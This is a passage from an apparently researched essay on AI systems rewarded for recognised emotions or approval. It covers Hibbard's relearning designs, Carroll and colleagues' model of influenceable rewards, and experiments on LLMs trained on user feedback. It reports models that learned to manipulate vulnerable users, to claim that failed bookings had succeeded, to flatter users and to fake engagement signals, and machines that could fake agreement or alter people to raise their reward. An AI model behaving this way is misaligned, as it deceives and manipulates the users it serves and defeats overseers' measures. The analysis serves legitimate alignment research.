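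The worst method in the fourth task, LAME, gives similar answers to clips with similar features. If the starting model is poor, this spreads its mistakes from clip to clip. LAME's F1 score fell to 12.3%, which suggests that it ended up giving nearly every clip the same answer. Yet it was one of the two best methods for moving from acted to natural speech. A developer without labels could not have known that LAME would do no harm in one setting and lose nine points in another. Developers therefore need some labels to decide whether to use a method, even one that runs without them.

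Almost nothing helped with the change from acted to natural speech. Dong and colleagues suggest that adaptation works best when a shift affects every input similarly, as when a whole set of photographs is blurred. Improvised emotion differs from scripted emotion in less regular ways. Even the improvised speech came from actors, whom the researchers had asked to recall a memory, so everyday speech could be harder still.

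### Why forcing a confident answer suits emotions badly

Six of the 11 methods work by making the model more certain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities $p_c$ for the emotions $c$,

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c,$$

and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Suppose a model hears a clip and gives sadness a probability of 0.5, anger 0.4 and happiness 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits. If an adjustment moves the probabilities to 0.9 for sadness and 0.1 for anger, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and the method counts this as progress.

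Making a hesitant model more confident is reasonable for many photographs of objects. An animal is a cat or a dog, so a model that hesitates usually lacks information, and a confident answer could be right. But a speaker may be sad and angry at once, and listeners may hear different emotions in the same sentence. If five of ten listeners would say sad, four angry and one happy, a model that first predicted those proportions was right, and the adjustment made its answer worse. *Pseudo-labelling* has the same problem when it turns an even split into a single label.

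Dong and colleagues give this as the main reason why both approaches generally failed. It is plausible, but their tests counted one answer per clip as correct, which ought to favour methods that produce a single clear answer. Ambiguity may have caused the failures in a simpler way. When two emotions are almost tied, the one slightly ahead is often wrong, and training on it makes the recogniser more confident in that mistake. Comparing results on clear and ambiguous clips would help to test both explanations.

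Even without ambiguity, a model can bring its entropy to zero by answering "sad" to everything with complete confidence. The entropy objective does not prevent this, because it contains no information about how anyone feels. For a distress monitor, false confidence could be worse than a small loss of accuracy, because a clinician who would ask more questions after seeing a probability of 0.5 may not do so after seeing 0.9.

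### A robot that adapted to faces while it bargained

Few experiments have tested relearning with live people whose behaviour depends on the result. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, had 66 students at a Turkish university bargain with a small humanoid robot over the destination, accommodation, season and events of a shared holiday. The student and the robot each had private preferences, and each received a *utility* between 0 and 1 based on how well the agreement matched their own. If they reached no agreement within ten minutes, both got zero.

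A camera filmed the student's face, and a recogniser estimated valence and *arousal* (also called activation). The robot compared each estimate with the previous one and added together the changes in valence and arousal. A total of zero or more pushed the robot to hold out for a better deal, while a negative total pushed it to concede. Larger changes had a stronger effect, though the robot also took account of the student's offers and the time left.

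Each student negotiated twice, and only the recogniser differed. In one session it was FaceChannel, a fixed network trained on a general collection of faces. In the other it was a system called CLIFER, which adapted to the student in four steps:

1. Before the main sessions, the student spent six minutes in a practice negotiation about groceries, and FaceChannel gave pseudo-labels to the frames from the camera.
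2. CLIFER grouped similar frames of the student's face and learned an estimate of valence and arousal for each group from those pseudo-labels.
3. During the real negotiation, it continued to update the groups in the background from new frames, again with FaceChannel's pseudo-labels.
4. It mixed in artificial faces from another network, a form of generative replay meant to prevent forgetting.

About half of the students met the adapting version first. The robot's average utility was 0.75 with the adapting version and 0.73 with the fixed version, an average difference of 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040). Students made concessions, meaning offers that were worse for themselves and better for the robot than their previous one, in 37.4% of their moves with the adapting version and 28.1% with the fixed version. Their own utility hardly changed (0.75 with the adapting version, 0.76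 with the fixed version). Keskin and colleagues tested whether the extra concessions explained the robot's gain and found no clear link.

These results are fairly fragile. In the first sessions alone, before anyone had used the other version, students conceded in 38.8% of moves with the adapting recogniser and 34.5% with the fixed one, and the confidence intervals for both concessions and utility were consistent with no difference. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the practice session from that of the later updates. A recogniser that learned from the practice session and then stayed fixed might have done just as well. The researchers did not measure forgetting, so the value of the artificial faces is unknown.

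The study has no evidence on whether the adapted recogniser was better at recognising emotion, because all its labels came from FaceChannel, which stayed frozen. Grouping similar frames can smooth out random errors, but if FaceChannel mistakes a student's look of concentration for anger, the group of concentrating faces gets the estimate for anger too. Keskin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of what the students felt. Students agreed somewhat more that the adapting robot had considered their emotional state (3.44 against 3.09 on a five-point scale), but a robot can give that impression without recognising anyone's emotions correctly.

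The adapted recogniser gave higher average arousal than FaceChannel for 76% of students, and its estimates varied much more. It may have picked up excitement that FaceChannel missed, or a more variable signal, accurate or not, may have made the robot bargain in a way that benefited it. A third condition, in which the robot received random scores with the same spread, would help distinguish these explanations. Asking students how they felt after each offer would test the estimates' validity directly.

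The robot's success doesn't show that its recogniser measures emotion, because a recogniser could help the robot without doing so. In a negotiation, the most useful thing to detect is that someone is about to give in. If developers kept whichever updates raised the robot's utility, they would gradually select a recogniser that detects weakness in bargaining, even though its outputs would still be labelled "valence" and "arousal". Keskin and colleagues warn that a fully self-interested version of the robot could exploit signs of tiredness or frustration by making aggressive offers when a person is most vulnerable.

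## Hibbard's proposal to relearn recognition from human agreement

In Bill Hibbard's 2004 design, the machine learns from people's agreement how to recognise both happiness and people. It doesn't start with a list of people to ask, so the recogniser helps to decide who can correct it. A university that retrains its distress classifier, by contrast, already knows who its students are and therefore whom to ask for labels.

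### The 2004 design as an algorithm

Hibbard described the design in one paragraph of a three-page paper. One set of learning processes recognises humans and their happiness, and agreement from "the currently recognized set of humans" reinforces it. A second set learns how to act in the world, and what reinforces it is human happiness, as the first set has learned to define it. As a loop, the design looks like this:

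1. Start with a group of recognised people, $H_0$, and criteria, $c_0$, for telling who is human and who is happy.
2. Apply the current criteria $c_t$, and let the people in $H_t$ agree or disagree with the results.
3. Adjust the criteria to increase agreement, which gives $c_{t+1}$.
4. Reward the machine's behaviour according to how happy the recognised people are by the current criteria.
5. Use the new criteria to find the new group $H_{t+1}$, and return to step 2.

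The paper does not specify how designers would choose the first group, how people would signal agreement or how much agreement is enough. In the proposed reward, long-term happiness should weigh heavily, and unhappiness should probably count for more than happiness, so that the machine concentrates on people who need help. The dead could continue to count as maximally unhappy, because otherwise the machine might increase its reward by letting unhappy people die.

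Hibbard compared the design to how people read one another. A father's mood depends partly on his daughter's expressions, and he keeps learning what they mean as she grows up. Hibbard also told the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), that people are good at learning what those close to them value, and that pessimism about machines doing the same is overdone.

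The analogy supports one part of the design, since people live with values that depend on recognition that keeps changing. It is weaker on how mistakes get corrected. A daughter whose father misreads her can protest, and she remains his daughter whether or not he understands her. If Hibbard's machine stops recognising someone, that person no longer counts in its reward and no longer has a say in the next correction.

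Hibbard's main reason for relearning was that people may take on new physical forms. In his 2005 paper, he imagined people moving their minds into machines, perhaps with more than two eyes or hands, and in a 2006 email he suggested that they might become superintelligences themselves. If a woman moved her mind into a machine, a fixed recogniser trained on faces would find no smile and might not recognise her as a person. With relearning, her friends can tell the recogniser that she is still human, and she can tell it that she is happy. But if she changes overnight and the old criteria no longer cover her, only her friends' answers count. If she changes gradually, she may stay in the recognised group throughout, so that her own answers also help to update the criteria.

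### Today's recognised people choose tomorrow's

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the machine recognises 900. It judges whether each of them is happy, and the person agrees or disagrees. The table also shows how many of the other 100 would agree if the machine asked them.

| Group | People | Agree with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and well understood | 800 | 795 |
| Recognised but poorly understood | 100 | 60 |
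| Not recognised | 100 | 40 |

Of the 900 recognised people, 855 agree, so the machine reports 95% agreement. Across the whole town, 895 of 1,000 people agree, or 89.5%.

If the machine then stops recognising the 100 people it understands poorly, 795 of the remaining 800 agree, and reported agreement rises to 99.4%. Nobody's answer has changed, and the true figure is still 89.5%.

This works for any group that agrees less than average. If $n$ recognised people have an average agreement of $A$, and the machine drops $g$ of them whose average is $a$, the new average is

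$$A'=\frac{nA-ga}{n-g},$$

which is higher than $A$ whenever $a<A$. The score also discourages the machine from fixing its original mistake. If it began to recognise the 100 people it had missed, reported agreement would fall from 95% to 89.5%.

Designers could instead reward the total number of agreements. The machine would then lose 60 agreements by dropping the 100 poorly understood people and gain 40 by recognising the missing 100. But it could also gain 1,000 by recognising 1,000 talking dolls that always say yes. Hibbard had noticed a similar problem with happiness, and suggested averaging so that the machine would gain nothing just by increasing the number of people.

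The design does have a defence against expelling people. The recognised group judges who is human as well as who is happy, so if the machine dropped 100 of its members, the other 800 would presumably object. If their objections count enough, the machine would gain nothing by dropping anyone everybody else plainly regards as human.

The defence does not protect people whom the rest of the town is content to leave out. Suppose a majority vote decides who belongs, and 46% of the 900 recognised people would admit the other 100. The 100 get 414 votes, fewer than the 451 they need, and stay out. If they had belonged from the start and voted for themselves, they would have had 514 votes out of 1,000 and stayed in. Everyone's opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the first group decided the outcome.

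### Counterfeit agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought agreement was as easy to fake as smiles. In a June 2006 email to Hibbard, he replaced the smiley faces with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" *Magical Categories* has a variation in which the machine mass-produces things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

Real people could not simply correct the machine because, as Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier email to Hibbard, a vast number of fake smiles would outweigh their frowns. Fake votes would outweigh real ones in the same way. If the machine recognised 99,000 speakers as people, agreement would still be 99% even if all 1,000 residents of the town objected.

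A machine that plans ahead could have a reason to build the speakers, provided that future criteria for happiness will determine its future rewards. Agreement trains only the recogniser, so the part of the machine that acts gets no reward for agreement itself. But that part does get more reward if the criteria become easier to meet, and fake agreement is a way to make them easier.

Hibbard appealed to human consensus, as he did for the smiley faces. This argument is convincing as long as the answers come from real people. If a machine mistook a loudspeaker for a person, almost everyone would soon tell it that it was wrong. The argument also holds for a monitor that can't build anything or influence who answers.

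Hibbard's proposal fails once the machine can influence the answers, because the recogniser learns what people agree on only from the signals it receives. If most of those signals come from loudspeakers, or from people the machine has frightened or paid, learning from them accurately makes the recogniser worse. Being able to tell loudspeakers from people wouldn't help if the reinforcement depends on the number of "yes" signals.

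There may also be no consensus about people who have taken on new physical forms, since others could easily disagree about whether a mind running on a computer is the same person, or a person at all. Agreement may therefore offer the least guidance in the case that gives Hibbard his best reason for relearning.

### Anchoring the group from outside

The score would be harder to inflate if something outside the machine determined who counts. The simplest option is a list that the machine can't edit. With all 1,000 residents on the list, agreement is 89.5% both before and after the machine stops recognising anyone. But someone has to compile the list, add newborn children, and decide whether the woman who moved into a computer stays on it.

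Random audits would be another option. Auditors could draw names from a register the machine doesn't keep, such as a census, and ask each person whether the machine recognises them and judges their happiness correctly. A sample of 50 residents would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of the 100 people the machine missed. The auditors would need a second sample, drawn from the machine's list, to find talking dolls or speakers. They would also have to reach people without the machine's interference.

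A right of appeal would let anyone whom the machine fails to recognise appeal to a human court. This requires little work, because only disputed cases need a hearing, and it can deal with new kinds of people who aren't in any census. Infants and unconscious patients would need someone to appeal for them. An appeal is also unlikely to remove a speaker from the list, since the speaker has no reason to complain.

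Hibbard's rule about the dead suggests a further safeguard, which is to keep counting everyone the machine drops as someone who disagrees. Dropping the 100 poorly understood people would then lower the agreement rate to 88.3% (795 out of 900). This protects only people the machine has recognised at least once.

All of these options rely on people to decide who counts, and people have got that terribly wrong before. Hibbard acknowledges this risk in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), noting that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery lasted for most of a century under the US constitution. An external standard can't prevent such mistakes, but it keeps the machine from raising its own score by making them.

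### From happy faces to a model of the world

After 2004, Hibbard kept the idea of relearning but changed much of the rest of his proposal. His 2005 paper gave priority to the least happy people, following the philosopher John Rawls. If the machine also decides who counts, this could increase its incentive to exclude people, because a machine scored on the happiness of the least happy person it recognises can immediately raise its score by ceasing to recognise that person. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, a talk based on a 2008 paper, still called for machines to "constantly relearn" to classify humans and their emotions, and widened their concern to the life satisfaction of all intelligent minds.

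Hibbard (2011) made a larger change in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposing to reward a machine for what it believes about the world rather than for what it observes. He explained the idea with his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. Because he cared about how they were, he had a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them.

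In the same way, the machine first learns a model $q$ of its surroundings from $h$, the history of its actions and observations. It then calculates its *utility*, the quantity it tries to maximise:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Each $z$ is a possible history of things the machine can't observe directly, such as who was speaking, and $u_q$ is the value of that history. Suppose a real person's agreement is worth 1 and a loudspeaker's is worth 0. If the machine hears "yes" and assigns a 10% probability to a person having said it, the utility is 0.1. If the machine built the loudspeaker, $h$ would include that action, so the machine would identify the loudspeaker as the source and gain nothing from the chirping.

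This is a much better answer to Yudkowsky's speakers than the appeal to consensus, but Hibbard demonstrated it only in two toy worlds with a few true-or-false variables. His argument also requires the world to be partly random, because a machine that could predict everything would have no reason to keep observing it. The designers must also describe "human" and "happy" before the machine has learned its model, and do so well enough for it to find the matching parts later. Hibbard expected the match to change as the model improved, so the machine would still be relearning whom to recognise.

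*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examined his argument using a closely related kind of utility function. It concluded that such functions do not guarantee that a machine will avoid *wireheading* (gaining reward by tampering with its source), because some directly favour self-deception. Hibbard told its authors that his functions were different in spirit from theirs.

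### Whose values judge the future

An accurate model does not stop a machine from changing people. If a machine operates on a woman's brain so that she approves of everything, her approval is real, and a correct calculation will count it. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, addresses this by specifying when people make their judgements.

That design has two stages. The first system only learns. It watches people talk to many separate, less capable AI systems and builds a model of the world that includes each person's values. The second system acts, and its designers give it a list of the people alive when it starts. It evaluates a possible future by having a simulation of each listed person, as they are today, explore that future and rate it from 0 to 1. It then combines the ratings, giving more weight to improving low ones.

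The table uses invented ratings to show what difference the timing makes.

| Possible future | Her rating by the values she would have then | Her rating by today's values |
|---|---|---|
| The machine cures her illness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The machine alters her brain so that anything pleases her | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| After years of thought, she decides to live as a mind in a computer | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A machine that acts on her future values will alter her brain, while one that acts on her present values will cure her illness and has no reason to change what she wants. But the second machine would also steer her away from the third future, in which she has changed her own mind for good reasons.

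Another advantage of using today's person as the judge is that she rates every future on the same scale, whereas people's standards for a 7 out of 10 can shift over the years. Her ratings could still be wrong because, as Hibbard noted, the simulated person sees the future without living in it. Nobody could check her rating of a future that never happens.

To prevent the machine from serving outdated values, Hibbard had it relearn them periodically. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls it a catastrophe if AI systems run the world by our old values, and asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern us now. The book writes the utility as a function of three histories,

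$$u(h_m,h_x,h'),$$

where $h_m$ is the history from which the machine learns its model, $h_x$ fixes the moment at which people judge, and $h'$ is the future they are judging. When choosing an action, the machine sets $h_x=h_m$, so the judges are always today's people, and "today" moves forward with each update.

If the woman decides to live in a computer, the next update will incorporate her new view. It will also incorporate the views of a woman whose brain someone else has altered, or whose values have shifted as a side effect of something the machine did for another reason. The design removes one motive for changing people, but it includes no check on how their values changed.

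The updates might also give a machine a motive to interfere with them. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) warned that a machine's present values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it will try to manipulate the learning. A machine that serves today's values and foresees the next update might try to stop people from changing their minds. Armstrong found a full solution for machines that use probability distributions over utility functions, but nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that kind. In his book, Hibbard treats this as one case of a broader conflict between what a machine is maximising and the rule that redefines it.

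The book's equations fix the list of people who count, so that the machine has no motive to create new people who are easier to please. But Hibbard suggested that the people on the list could redefine it by consensus at each step, which would let them admit "new beings created by novel means". This brings back the circularity of the 2004 proposal. He did not say how much agreement makes a consensus, and a strict standard isn't necessarily safer. If staying on a list of 1,000 people takes 90% approval, any 101 members can remove someone by withholding approval.

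Hibbard's proposal is far from a working system. He wrote that no computer in this universe could calculate his equations exactly, so any real machine would have to approximate them. He also changed his mind about putting the least happy person first, partly because the machine might spend all its effort on someone it could never console. The milder weighting he chose helps minorities only if the list of people includes them.

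In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard left open how people today would value futures in which their values have changed. The answer could determine how much freedom his design leaves them. If the woman trusts her own later judgement, she might rate the third future 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the machine could help her reach it without waiting for an update. She would first have to distinguish it from the second future, in which she would seem at least as satisfied.

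## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for the states it recognises

Suppose a companion chatbot is rewarded more when a recogniser gives its user a higher score for contentment. The user has lost touch with her friends and scores 40 out of 100. The chatbot could raise her score by helping her get back in touch with them. It could find that she scores 90 whenever she types a heart, and get her to type more of them. Or it could gradually persuade her that friends aren't worth the trouble, until she is happy to spend every evening talking to it.

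When the chatbot coaxes hearts out of the user, it is *faking the signal*, because its score rises but she feels no better. When it talks her out of wanting friends, it is *changing the person*, since she really is more contented but has become easier to please. With a perfect recogniser, the chatbot would gain nothing by faking the signal, but it would still be rewarded for changing her, because the recogniser would correctly detect her contentment.

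Under Hibbard's 2001 proposal, an AI system could earn reward by faking the emotional states it recognises or by altering people's brains. His 2014 book illustrates the second danger with a drawing of a machine operating on a man's brain so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him. The model-based utility functions he proposed in 2011 discourage faking but not brain surgery, so he later proposed that people alive today judge the future.

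### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the standard for a good outcome stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, describes each step $t$ by the state of the outside world $s_t$, the AI's action $a_t$ and the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person:

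$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{T}(\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

A person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives each step a score, $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The same person may score the same step differently in another state, so someone has to decide which score to use.

The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he remains one as long as the AI keeps showing it to him. The original Bob scores the content at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100.

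Suppose the AI's objective is the total of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that step. This is *real-time reward*:

$$U_{\text{RT}}=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots,$$

with one term for each step up to the *horizon* $H$, the number of steps the AI takes into account. The totals are:

| Steps | Show the content every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
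| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The first showing of the content gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, so the total reward from influencing Bob becomes positive at the third step. This can happen even with a perfect recogniser, which would correctly measure that Bob hated the content at first and later loved it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible cognitive states and can't change back. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon. The condition doesn't include the points lost in making the change, because a one-off loss becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps. If Bob's first exposure reduced the score by a million points instead of 100, influence would still give a higher total score from step 11,113 onward.

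The same numbers also fit an example in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She dislikes the nudge at the time but is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to the conspiracy content. The two cases have the same scores and transitions, so no formula based only on these can allow one and forbid the other.

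### Frozen and relearned recognisers

*Initial reward* scores every step with $R_{\theta_0}$, the reward function the person had at the start. Hibbard gives the example of a man looking at a syringe of an addictive drug. He imagines life as an addict and judges it by what he cares about now, which includes his health and family, so he refuses. An AI that used Bob's original scores would likewise leave him alone.

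A recogniser that keeps relearning from people as they are now resembles real-time reward. One frozen at the start only partly resembles initial reward, because it applies its old criteria to people's present expressions. If Bob the conspiracy theorist smiles at his screen, a smile detector trained years earlier will count him as happy, so freezing the recogniser doesn't remove the incentive to change Bob. Removing that incentive would require a model that predicts how the original Bob would judge each step. This is close to Hibbard's later design, in which simulations of today's people rate possible futures.

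A model of that kind can cause *lock-in*, holding people to the views they had when the developers learned the reward. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point. The AI will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he starts to lose interest, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose reward comes from a client's initial preferences. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

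Maximising initial reward can also push people away from their starting state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that maximises his initial scores will urge him to become one. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores it −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

Periodic retraining may only record the approval of a person the AI has already changed, which would leave the lock-in in place. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developers ask what he wants, he will say he wants more of the same, and the new reward will match the old one. An audit that compares the recogniser's output with his own report will find no error, because he is sincere. If a friend had talked him out of his beliefs, retraining could register the change, but only if the developers asked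 before the AI changed him back.

Retraining, like the periodic updates in Hibbard's later design, can give an AI that plans past the next update a reason to change people before it happens. A recogniser that only makes predictions can also help bring about what it predicts, but its training does not favour doing so. When recognised happiness is the reward, training favours behaviour that changes people in ways that increase the reward.

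### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. In the table, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does to Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | Influences him | Favours influence whenever later gains exceed its cost |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | Influences him, even with a single step | Ignores all earlier objections |
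| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Lock-in, and possible misery for the later person |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and still creates the unhappy poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, if he develops as he would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence, and often everything except inaction |
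| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designers consider right | Depends on their choice | Designers have to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version Bob could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Some systems already in use approximate these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. The standard way to train language models on human preferences comes close to final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

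ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal, and it allows influence only if every version of the person would accept it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that version $\theta$ expects from the AI's policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is acceptable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

ParetoUD picks an acceptable policy that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. The original Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so only inaction is acceptable. The tired Diana objects to being nudged, so the personal trainer also does nothing.

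Unanimity also gives people only limited protection. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, although his score for his own day falls from −1 to −5. He still misses his target by one unit, so the whole drop comes from anxiety. Every version of him prefers two units to one and is equally anxious in both outcomes, so the comparison never counts the anxiety against the AI. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess and acknowledge that their model can't directly express what people feel about being changed.

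Emotions cause particular trouble for constrained real-time reward. If the cognitive state includes passing moods, a chatbot that cheers someone up has made that person's state differ from how it would have developed without the chatbot, which the constraint forbids. Carroll and colleagues think that passing states such as hunger should generally not count as changes in what a person wants. But they add that such states are very hard to separate from preferences, and that current methods for learning rewards mix the two.

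Most of the objectives also need judgements that a recogniser can't supply. A recogniser measures a person's current state, which is enough for real-time or myopic reward. Other objectives depend on what Bob would say if he had never seen the content, or what he might say in the future. Developers would have to predict those judgements, and often nobody could check the predictions.

### Objections and a later proposal

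If the scores are right, perhaps the AI should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since he suffers once and then enjoys himself for as long as the content lasts. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument adds scores up over time and treats 100 points from one Bob as equal to 100 from another, and that both steps are contested. The scores would also be unstable if each Bob knew how the AI would use them. The original Bob could change his score from −100 to −100,000 to outweigh his later self's score, and the later Bob could then raise his own.

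Mathematically, ordinary reinforcement learning can handle this if the designers treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world, but they must first decide whose judgement to use. If they choose the current Bob's, they are back to real-time reward.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to ParetoUD in *Constructive Alignment*. They think that it would usually recommend inaction, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing the people who use them. They propose instead maximising an estimate of a person's wellbeing over time, with limits on how the system may change that person. One limit is on conflict among the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, still endorses what happened.

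Neither of these would protect Bob. A committed conspiracy theorist may have no inner conflict, and he will endorse his conversion for the same reason that final reward favours it. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and only this limit could protect Bob. They present their framework as a sketch and do not say how large a shift is acceptable. A strict limit would protect Bob but also stop the personal trainer from helping Diana.

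### Language models trained on users' reactions

Experiments show that language models can learn these strategies through training. The clearest demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from a second language model that played the user. The models at first behaved acceptably in almost every case, but within a few rounds of training they had learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

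In one scenario, which resembles Bob's, a simulated user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up is unrealistic. Still, within the simulation the users were genuinely satisfied, and their higher ratings came from something the model had led them to do.

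In a simulated therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to pick out these users from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A recogniser that averaged wellbeing over all users could easily miss such harm too.

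Developers would presumably try to prevent this, and Williams and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, but did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead.

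These results depend on simulated users that the researchers instructed to reward bad behaviour. They show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common those users are.

Meta has tested a learned predictor of reactions on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart emoji, which they call a Love Reaction. Before anyone used the predictor as a reward, its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates of real reactions.

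The researchers then trained chatbots to raise this predicted score, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Love Reactions rose by 9.7% in a live test when the prediction had a small weight, and by 28% when the weight was tripled. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Over-optimised models also learned to end replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use the heart reaction to close a conversation.

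The goodbye messages are an example of faking the signal. The 0.95 correlation did not reveal this problem because it was measured on chatbots that nobody had trained to raise the score. Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Han and colleagues did not ask users whether they felt better.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a product already in wide use. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it started withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks one of the update's several changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably made the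 model more agreeable.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. If those users did like the replies, even a perfect detector of approval would have led to the same mistake. The episode doesn't show that the model had a lasting effect on anyone, since it was in use for only a few days and OpenAI reports no measurements of users' wellbeing.

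*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained them to be engaging, mainly by rewarding replies that models predicted annotators would prefer. For the twelfth version, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new chatbot's replies higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but real engagement fell. The chatbot had begun to overuse emojis, among other things. The developers noticed the drop because they also measured engagement directly, in seven-day trials with randomly chosen users.

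The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the reply that annotators preferred in 61% of live-chat comparisons from its own period, but in only 50% or 51% on three later batches, which is about chance. Models retrained on each new batch scored 63% to 67% on that batch. The chatbots' replies had also changed, so the decline may not reflect a change in people's tastes. But it suggests that a reward model can need retraining within weeks when training keeps changing the system it scores.

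Relearning kept these chatbots engaging, and seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement. But Nie and colleagues measured how much people used the product, not how they felt, so a user who had become dependent on a chatbot would also have counted as a success. A seven-day trial is also probably too short to detect a lasting change in what someone wants.

Rewarding a model for human approval often rewards flattery, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why. It proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among the original model's highest-scoring replies than among its replies overall. For example, if 20% of all replies flatter the user but 40% of the highest-scoring ones do, training towards high scores will produce more flattery.

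How much AI systems can change people is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which models became about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive for each tenfold increase in training computation. Tailoring messages to the individual added about three points in some studies and little or nothing in others. Models also become more persuasive if developers train them on whether they convinced people. These effects are mostly small, but a chatbot has many more chances to persuade someone who talks to it every day than it would in a typical experiment.

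### Keeping the recogniser out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to use the recogniser only as a monitor, so that training puts no direct pressure on the AI to fake the signal or change the person. Wang and colleagues use a more limited defence. They reward a model for a simulated user's emotion, but take the score from the simulated user itself instead of a learned reward model, to make it harder to game. That could reduce faking, but it wouldn't discourage a model from changing real users.

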